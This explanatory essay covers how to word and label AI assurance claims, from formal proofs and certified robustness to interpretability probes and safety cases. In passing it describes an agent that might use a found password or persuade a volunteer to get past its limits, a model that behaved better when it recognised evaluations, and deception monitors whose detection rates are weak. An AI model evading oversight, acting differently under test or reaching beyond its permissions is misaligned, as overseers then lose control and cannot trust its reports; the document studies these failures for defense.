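Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They turned the tests' expected results into theorems about every input below a set size, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs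 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

No amount of fuzzing could show this, since there are over 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude, while trying to prove the theorems, also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

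Even so, "the library is secure" would overstate the result. The table compares what a reader might infer from that sentence with what the proofs cover.

| A reader of "the library is secure" may assume | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Every function, however a program calls it | 239 test entry points across the 123 libraries |
| Any input | Inputs under 64 MB |
| No security flaws of any kind | No crashes, memory errors or failed assertions |
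| Any computer | A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed memory budget |
| Any program that uses the library | Single-threaded programs with all their code in one file |
| The version already installed | In some cases, a version that Claude had first patched |

The limit on the kind of flaw matters most. A password library that accepted every password would never crash, so it could satisfy the theorem. The type of computer also matters. Leip notes that Anthropic acknowledges most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard C library, glibc. To compare two pieces of text, glibc used 316 instructions on the processor Leip studied, while the simpler library in the RISC-V work has a version with 14, so a proof about that version does not cover glibc's.

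An accurate summary would be: "For 239 test programs built from these libraries, no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, memory error or failed assertion in the modeled environment." Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and is not reassured when a developer uses the phrase.

Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal show how much of a large proof people still have to trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. A reviewer can leave the 6.5 million lines to the proof checker but must read the 26,000. As a form of positive control, the team restored two historical bugs in test programs and proved that each violated one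 of the security theorems, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). This check would have exposed a specification too weak to exclude those bugs.

The same article reports that the proofs cover one-to-one messaging in a small test program and exclude key generation. If the excluded code produced guessable keys, an attacker could read messages even though all the theorems held.

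### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and for small networks a computer can calculate limits on the output. If one unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits for the whole network, and if the correct answer scores highest everywhere within them, no input in the original range can change the result. The method treats each value as if it could reach its extremes independently of the others, so the limits usually widen with every layer and may become too wide in a deep network to prove anything.

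Randomized smoothing, the noise-based method for image classifiers mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the network gives the same answer with probability at least *p* (above one half) when random noise of standard deviation *σ* is added to every value in the picture, the most common answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

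*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, each of which ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

Suppose a network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "stop sign", with *σ* = 0.5. At 99.9% confidence, *p* is at least 0.989. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even that.

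Because *p* comes from a sample, the certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and its radius is limited. Even if all 100,000 copies had received the same label, the lower bound on *p* would be 0.99993 and the radius about 1.9. The certificate also does not show that "stop sign" is the right answer.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later reached 71% at the same radius by removing the noise with a second network before classifying the picture. These percentages are rates on a test set, so they need a separate sampling label.

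Language models need a different method, because words do not change by small amounts. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who add a string of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. Their defense runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on every shortened version with up to, say, 20 word-pieces erased from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added 20 or fewer, one of those versions is the original request, so the defense catches the attacked request whenever the filter would have caught the original. How often the filter catches original requests has to be estimated by sampling, and the guarantee does not cover attackers who reword the request.

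### Compact proofs of model performance

Nobody can run a language model on every input, so a proof of its accuracy must be much shorter than the list of inputs. A proof that short has to use some explanation of how the model works.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check one by one. A shorter proof might first establish how strongly the model favors the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then use those results to bound its accuracy on longer lists.

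"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was that a proof has to assume each unexplained part of the model reduces accuracy as much as possible. These worst cases add up, so the guaranteed accuracy can be far below the real accuracy.

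A compact proof gives a guarantee about a rate, for example that a model is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs. The proof needs no random sample, but the model may still do worse on the inputs its users send.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 inputs. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained.

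Nobody appears to have published a compact proof for a language model in commercial use. The large proofs of 2026 concern ordinary software, and Gross and Agrawal also co-wrote Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries. According to OpenNET, each of those programs typically has 18,000 instructions and requires about 600,000 lines of proof. A leading language model has billions of weights, and there is no agreed formal statement of what most of its answers should be.

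### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be probabilistic, for example an upper bound on the chance of a harmful outcome.

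The main objection is that proof cannot validate the specification or the world model. Tolmach and Klaus make the same point about ordinary software, where a checker cannot determine whether the model matches the program or the specification matches what people want. Validation is much harder when the effects are social, as with the donor agent. A specification might require that no email reveal who made an anonymous gift. An email that thanks "our friend at the bakery" reveals the donor only to readers who know that the village has one baker. A proof that an email is safe would therefore need a world model that includes what every recipient already knows.

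Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a perfect world model is out of reach and offer several replies. The model can include its own uncertainty and make cautious assumptions, so that a certificate covers many possible worlds. During use, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch the AI to a safer fallback when they don't match. People can inspect and debate a written specification, which they cannot do with goals encoded in a network's weights. Developers can also begin with narrow tasks, for which a sufficient model may be feasible.

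The last reply is the strongest. Engineers already have good models of a robot arm or a power grid, and a guarantee about either would be valuable. For a general assistant, the replies make errors in the world model less dangerous but don't show that the model is accurate, so a label on the certificate would have to mark that premise as "judgment". Bloomfield and Rushby call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals speculative because they think the required understanding of machine-learned systems is currently infeasible. The software proofs of 2026 weaken one reason for doubt, the effort needed to produce proofs. Google DeepMind's work on Signal took four weeks, while earlier projects needed years of expert effort. But as Tolmach and Klaus argue, now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications and models, where the objection to Guaranteed Safe AI applies.

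### Permissions and isolation

A guarantee can cover the system around an AI model rather than the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and urge developers to concentrate on the latter. They would surround the AI with simpler software that checks it and separate the AI from critical parts of the system.

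The charity's database rule follows this approach. It works no matter how a thief phrases a request or whether the agent recognizes a test. Staff can also replace the model without repeating the proof, as long as the new model uses the same account.

Staff check the rule by listing every role the agent's account holds and every table, saved query and stored program those roles can reach. Saved queries need particular care because an accountant may have created one that shows donors' names with their card numbers, and the agent could read the numbers through it even without access to the original table.

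Suppose the check finds no such route. A donor then emails a scanned bank form, and a staff member asks the agent to summarize the day's messages for a committee. The agent opens the attachment and copies the account number into its summary. The rule has worked as proved, since nothing read the payment fields, but the charity has still disclosed payment details.

The charity could add a guarantee by having a separate program block any outgoing email that contains an account number from the database. This would stop the summary if the donor's number were already on file and the agent copied it digit for digit. It would miss a new number, or one that the agent wrote out in words. Isolating the agent that reads attachments would cover more cases. If that agent cannot send anything, its mistakes cannot leave the charity unless a person or another program passes them on.

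Such limits also rest on assumptions that an agent might defeat. It could find a staff password in an old email and log in as someone else, or persuade a volunteer to paste the details into a message. The assumption that the agent has only one account therefore needs its own evidence, such as a search of its files for passwords.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that outside checks are harder when the checker needs AI to understand its surroundings, as in a self-driving car. For open-ended office work, even specifying what counts as correct may be difficult. Permissions are most useful against harms that require a definite action, such as reading a field, making a payment or deleting a file, and do little about bad advice.

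Cryptography can also guarantee which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A customer could then detect a routing service that secretly substituted a cheaper model. Such a proof supports the part of a label's scope that names the system version, but that model may still give a harmful answer.

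### What a guarantee label should record

The label below, for the charity's database rule, states the property in checkable terms and lists the kind of evidence for each important assumption.

| Entry | The charity's agent |
|---|---|
| Exact property | The agent's account has no permission to read the payment fields, directly or through a saved query or stored program |
| Cases covered | Every permission in the database on December 1; complete check |
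| Model of the system | The database's own list of permissions, interpreted by its published rules |
| Assumption: the database enforces its permissions | Judgment, based on the supplier's documentation; 200 attempted reads, all refused |
| Assumption: the agent has no other account | Failed search of its files and settings for passwords; chance of detection unknown |
| Trusted parts | The checking program, which two staff members reviewed; the database software; the server |
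| Positive control | Staff planted five forbidden permissions, and the program found all five |
| Not covered | Payment details in attachments, free-text notes or messages from staff |
| What would overturn it | Any record of the agent's account reading a payment field |
| Expiry | Any change to permissions, saved queries or database software |

A reviewer should spend more time on the two assumptions than on the checking program, because they rest on weaker evidence.

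A poor sentence for the charity's report would be: "We have formally verified that the agent cannot leak payment details."

A corrected version would read, "A complete check of our database permissions on December 1 found no way for the agent's account to read the payment fields. This protection depends on the database enforcing its permissions and on the agent having no other account. The agent can still read payment details in email attachments and free-text notes, and these permissions don't prevent it from disclosing them."

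## Claims about what happens inside a model

The charity's database permissions limit what its agent can read, but not what the agent does with the data it reads. Suppose a contractor offers an alarm that monitors the agent's internal computation as it writes. Staff stage 50 disclosures by telling the agent to include confidential data in its drafts, and mix them with 500 clean drafts. The alarm separates the two groups with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.97. This means that a randomly chosen disclosure has a 97% chance of getting a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean draft. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

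The contractor's report concludes that "the agent knows when it is disclosing data". The 0.97 does not support that conclusion, though interpretability researchers often make similar claims. To label such claims, an author has to separate what researchers observed in the model from what they changed in it.

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recomputes them layer by layer to produce the next word. The charity's alarm is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a statement is false, from the activations at one layer.

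Other methods change the activations. Activation patching copies them from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to an average value, and measures how the model's behavior changes. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the model toward a behavior such as refusing.

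A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, such as legal language, and often have another model describe the feature. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. They usually test a proposed circuit by patching or ablation.

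### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability questions into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions of association ask whether two things occur together. Questions of intervention ask whether changing one thing changes another. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

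The main example is how a chatbot refuses harmful requests. To study association, researchers note which prompts the model refuses and train a probe to predict refusal from one layer's activations. If the probe works, they can write that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might have detected the name of a weapon, for example, and passed that information both to the probed layer and, by another route, to whatever produces the refusal.

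To test whether a layer affects refusal, researchers replace its activations or add a steering vector, then compare how often the model refuses with and without the change. If the rate changes, they can claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. They can't call the layer *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might have the same effect, and they can't assume the result holds for new jailbreaks.

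When a jailbreak succeeds on a prompt, a researcher can ask counterfactually what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability papers are supported only by evidence from interventions. A full counterfactual takes three steps: infer from the observed run everything else that determined the outcome, change one thing, and predict the new result with the rest held fixed. Patching performs only the second step. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, which establishes how that change affects that answer. But they usually want to say that a concept, such as the model's recognition of harm, made the difference, and the rerun doesn't show that the activation carries that concept and nothing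 else.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

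The paper's remedy is to run the same method on randomized copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the real network, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, none of which matches the real network, *p* is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an early language model, that predicted whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. A random network scrambles the word "terrible" in much the same way each time, so a probe can still learn to recognize it. The probes' success therefore depended largely on information already in the text.

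Some probes outperform random baselines. In BERT's middle layers, probes for grammatical categories did better on the trained model than on randomized copies. In another model, probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names beat the baseline in the final layers, although the model's initial word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation.

A common quality score for sparse autoencoders measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained and randomized versions of the Pythia language models. The descriptions can be accurate in both cases, but the score does not capture how the features differ. In randomized networks, they mostly responded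 to one or a few specific word-pieces, while in trained networks they became more varied in later layers. The gap between trained and randomized scores was wider for the smallest models, so a check on a small model may not apply to a large one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Autoencoders whose features stayed fixed at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 versus 0.72). By contrast, *SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on a real model did significantly better than those trained on a random model on most tests that used human labels, though only slightly better on automated interpretability scores. An author who cites a score should therefore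 also report a random baseline's score on the same test.

### Several explanations for one result

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every rival, except those that differ in ways that don't matter. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, the sum is identifiable but the numbers are not. Comparing a result with a random baseline doesn't show that an explanation is identifiable, because a real effect may still have several incompatible explanations.

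*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the answer unchanged. Yavuz tested similar questions on three smaller models. Answering each question took two steps, such as going from the film to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the one-step question about the hero. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

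Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer. The 12 neurons did affect the answer, but in those cases no single neuron was needed to flip it. They also affected the answers to other questions, but much more weakly.

A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how a random control alone could mislead researchers into thinking they had found neurons that encode capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for its answers, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to any particular capital.

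Analysts can also reach different conclusions by choosing different settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit that GPT-2, a small language model, uses to complete a sentence with the right person's name. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published work, and summarized each resulting circuit in a short statement of its size and location. About half the combinations gave no usable circuit. Among the rest, two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

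Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore does better than chance, but two auditors using it could easily file contradictory reports. The study covers one small model and one task, and results may differ for larger models.

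Steering has the same limitation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many different vectors change a model's behavior in the same way, so a vector that makes a model more honest may not be the model's own representation of honesty. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. It found many circuits that reproduced a network's behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit.

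When several explanations fit the same data, more data of the same kind will not show which is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation when a method only predicts, as a probe does, and trying more targeted interventions when a network has several routes to the same answer. If several explanations still fit, authors should report all of them.

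### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues measured how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond the level of their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, and assigned one level to each claim's method and another to its wording. Among methods, probing counted as association and patching as intervention. Among wordings, "predicts" and "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" as counterfactual.

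Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their method supported. The gap was one level in 76 claims, typically because a patching result was described as "the circuit". It was two levels in the other 23, as when a probe's success was reported as the model "encodes" a concept. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. On average, 64% of the claims in a circuit-discovery paper had a gap, compared with 35% in a paper about practical applications.

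The percentage depends on who does the coding. Seven AI models, including another run of Claude Opus 4.5, coded the same claims with the same rules, and their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement on the level of the wording fell short of the standard that Joshi and colleagues set in advance. People checked 43 of the 186 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of those, mostly for errors about where the claim appeared. Hedged claims such as "may encode" counted the same as unhedged ones. Leaving out gaps that rested only on conventional phrases would lower the rate to 47%. The papers were not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole field. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could misunderstand the papers, not whether the findings are wrong.

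The coding rules classify "encodes" as counterfactual wording, but the accompanying checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by writing "is decodable from".

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims require. For example, patching supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch does not activate another, normally dormant route through the network. For the study, one person coded ten well-known papers on four dimensions.

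| Dimension | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit and 8 implicit; none named a basis for identifying the cause |
| Assumptions in the main text | None in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all |
| Test that could prove an assumption wrong | None; 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis; 7 had nothing |
| Performance score used in place of stated assumptions | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

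The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. In one, Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the right direction in a model's activations and got the expected change in behavior. A different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change, so the high score did not show which direction the model used.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 other papers, and the coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so this result shows little about the papers' main texts. Lin and Liu want authors to say in each paper's abstract whether the claim is causal. They also want authors to name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions,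 test each core assumption or say what would refute it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They concede that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate.

### Wording for each kind of evidence

The causal levels describe what a claim is about. A label also needs to state the kind of evidence, because an intervention tested on five prompts is at the same level as one tested on 5,000. The table gives the kind of evidence for five typical findings. Its numbers are invented, except for the 4,096 subsets.

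| Finding | Kind of evidence | Supported wording | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal correctly on 95% of 2,000 prompts | Sampling | "Refusal is decodable from layer 12 on prompts like these" | "Layer 12 encodes refusal" |
| Ablating a component cuts refusals from 90% to 40% on 500 prompts | Sampling | "Ablating this component reduced refusals on these prompts" | "This component is the refusal mechanism" |
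| Patching 12 neurons changes one answer | A single case, which proves that the effect exists | "Patching these neurons can change the answer" | "The answer is stored in these neurons" |
| Researchers inspect a model's features and find none for deception | Failed search | "We found no deception feature; the same search found 6 of 10 planted ones" | "The model has no deceptive features" |
| Of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, no two without a shared neuron both flip the answer | Constructive guarantee for one prompt | "Among these 12 neurons, no separate groups each flip this answer" | "No other neurons could do this" |

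The ablation result counts as sampling evidence only if researchers drew the 500 prompts at random. Constructive guarantees about a network's internals are rare, and most are compact proofs about very small networks.

"No deceptive feature was found" is probably the most tempting of these claims for a safety case, and it needs a positive control. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variance in the activations. The best type recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, and a feature for deceiving a donor might well be rare.

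If a search had an 8% chance of detecting an existing deception feature and never gave a false positive, finding nothing would multiply the odds that one exists by only 0.92. Nobody knows the detection rate for a real model. Researchers can estimate it for particular behaviors by planting those behaviors in copies of the model and measuring how often the search finds them, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for whole audits.

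### What 0.97 supports for the donor agent

The charity's 0.97 is sampling evidence of an association. With 50 staged disclosures and 500 clean drafts, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.99. The result supports the claim that the agent's activations contain information that distinguishes staged disclosures from clean drafts like those in the trial.

The share of disclosures that the alarm catches depends on how many false alarms the charity will tolerate, so it need not be 97%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of innocent steps, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

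Suppose the charity's alarm performs the same way, and the agent discloses data in 5 of the 50,000 emails it writes in a year. At the 2% setting, staff would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to catch about three of the five disclosures. At the 1% setting, they would check about 500 false alarms and catch about one disclosure. The trial is also too small to set the threshold precisely. A 1% rate in the trial means five false alarms in 500 clean drafts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.3%.

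Real disclosures may look quite different from staged ones. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.72 on examples from outside their training data, and caught 2–8% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested one probe in three new settings, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while probes trained on those settings scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The information was there each time, but the original probe had learned a pattern that did not carry over. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception, and only half ranked among the top three for their own type.

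The charity should also find out whether it needs to look inside the agent at all. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested two monitors on 762 new requests, with both set to allow at most 5% false alarms. The monitor that used the model's activations caught 71% of cases, and the one that used only observable information caught 62%. Activations gave a useful improvement, but most of the performance did not require them. For the charity, an ordinary program that searches drafts for account numbers might do nearly as well.

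The checklist by Joshi and colleagues has seven items, which the table fills in for the alarm.

| Item | The charity's alarm |
|---|---|
| What the researcher measured | AUROC of a probe on one layer, for 50 staged disclosures and 500 clean drafts |
| Level of the method | Association |
| Level the claim requires | Association for "staged disclosures are decodable"; higher for "the agent knows it is disclosing" |
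| Does the method reach that level? | Yes for the wording about decoding; no for the wording about knowledge |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The probe detects the staff's instruction to disclose, or an account number in the draft |
| Robustness checks | None yet; no randomized network or text-only monitor tried |
| Where the claim applies | This version of the agent and staged disclosures; not accidental ones |

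Staff could rule out one of these alternatives by giving the agent similar instructions about harmless data and checking whether the alarm still goes off. To support a claim at the level of intervention, the contractor would have to change the activations that the probe reads and count how often the agent then discloses data. As in Yavuz's experiment with capital cities, the controls should include activations from other drafts as well as random changes. Even if the effect were clear, to show that the agent "knows" something the contractor would also have to say what the agent would do differently if it didn't know, and test that.

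### Judging a method by its usefulness

Many engineers would reply that they don't care what a probe represents if it catches disclosures. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends a version of this view. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical scores, and concluded that it had learned little from those scores about whether the method was useful. It now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a real goal.

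Their leading example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior in existing tests because it often recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognized tests. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

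Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy task and fail elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. The team thinks this result shows the value of testing on tasks, while Joshi and colleagues think it was predictable because the training data had never determined which features would carry over. Both lessons seem right. Testing on unfamiliar data exposed the failure without any theory, but a theory could help researchers choose which unfamiliar data to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness needs a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

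The pragmatic reply works for claims about performance on a stated task, such as "the alarm caught 57% of disclosures at a 2% false-alarm rate on last month's drafts" or "subtracting this vector raised the rate of misaligned behavior in these tests". Such claims need only a sampling label and remain true even if many other vectors or probes would work equally well. The reply doesn't support the claim that 8% is Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misalignment, because the vector might have had side effects. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

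It also doesn't protect claims about performance on a different task. The company's team warns that a lie detector might pass a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, but miss strategic deception. The charity can therefore use its alarm without knowing what the probe detects, as long as staff keep measuring how well the alarm works on real drafts. They should not cite a silent alarm as evidence that the agent isn't trying to disclose data, because the trial tested only disclosures that staff had asked for.

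## Combining labeled claims into a safety case

The charity's trustees have to decide whether the agent may handle donor records for the next year. Separate labels do not settle that. Somebody has to argue from the labeled claims to the decision, and the argument might need five premises:

1. On requests like last year's, the agent discloses confidential data in fewer than 4 of every 10,000 drafts (sampling).
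2. An outsider with three days to spend could not trick it into a disclosure (failed search).
3. Its account cannot read the payment fields (constructive guarantee).
4. Next year's requests will resemble last year's, and the agent will behave as it did in the tests (judgment).
5. It poses no other danger serious enough to change the decision (judgment).

If all five are true and the trustees can accept that rate, the agent is safe enough for a year's use.

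### Toulmin's qualifier and two notations

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into parts. In his example, a man named Harry was born in Bermuda (the grounds), so, presumably (the qualifier), he is a British subject (the claim). The warrant for this step is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects, and the backing for that rule is the nationality laws. A rebuttal names the exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

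The qualifier expresses how much force the warrant gives the step, so nobody can choose it by looking at the grounds alone. Harry's birth certificate may be beyond doubt, and the right word is still "presumably". The fields of a label correspond roughly to Toulmin's parts:

| Part of the argument | Label field | The charity's forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Form of claim, scope | Fewer than 4 disclosures in every 10,000 drafts |
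| Grounds | Kind of evidence, extent | 10,000 past requests drawn at random, no disclosures flagged |
| Warrant | Linking assumption | Premise 4 |
| Qualifier | Confidence | Moderate |
| Rebuttal | What would overturn it | Several disclosures in the first weeks of use |

Safety engineers usually draw an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which grew out of work at the University of York in the 1990s, rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms hold the strategy for dividing a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence ("solutions"). Other shapes mark context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses only the three kinds of node in its name. Its argument node sits between a claim and its support, which gives an author an obvious place to defend the inference. In GSN the strategy box is optional,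 and many diagrams have only an arrow between a claim and its support.

### Where a label attaches

A label at the bottom of the tree has to describe both the evidence and the inference from it, because one can be weak even when the other is strong. The charity's permission check is excellent evidence for premise 3, but it would be poor support for "the agent cannot leak payment details", since email attachments contain them too. Conversely, one real leak would prove that the agent can leak, but a volunteer's vague memory of a leak is weak evidence that it happened.

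Higher-level claims in a safety case add no new evidence, so their labels can describe only the inference from the claims below them. The author has to check whether the lower claims, if true, guarantee the higher one. If they don't, the author can add a premise that completes the inference, as premise 5 does, and label it too.

A conclusion's label should keep the different kinds of evidence behind it separate. The conclusion about the agent depends on a sample, a search, a complete check and two judgments, and its label should list all five, starting with the one the trustees have most reason to doubt. "Supported by formal verification and 10,000 tests" would be true of premises 3 and 1, but it would leave out the two judgments, where the decision is most likely to go wrong.

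### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose the trustees give each of the five premises a 95% probability of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. However the premises depend on each other, the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, 5 × 5% = 25%. The chance that all five are true is therefore at least 75%. It is at most 95%, which happens if the premises are either all true or all false.

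If five premises are each 95% likely to be true, their doubts add up to 25%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75%. Assuming the premises are independent raises that figure only to about 77%, so the trustees may as well add the doubts. With 20 such premises, the chance that all are true is 36% if they are independent, but adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero.

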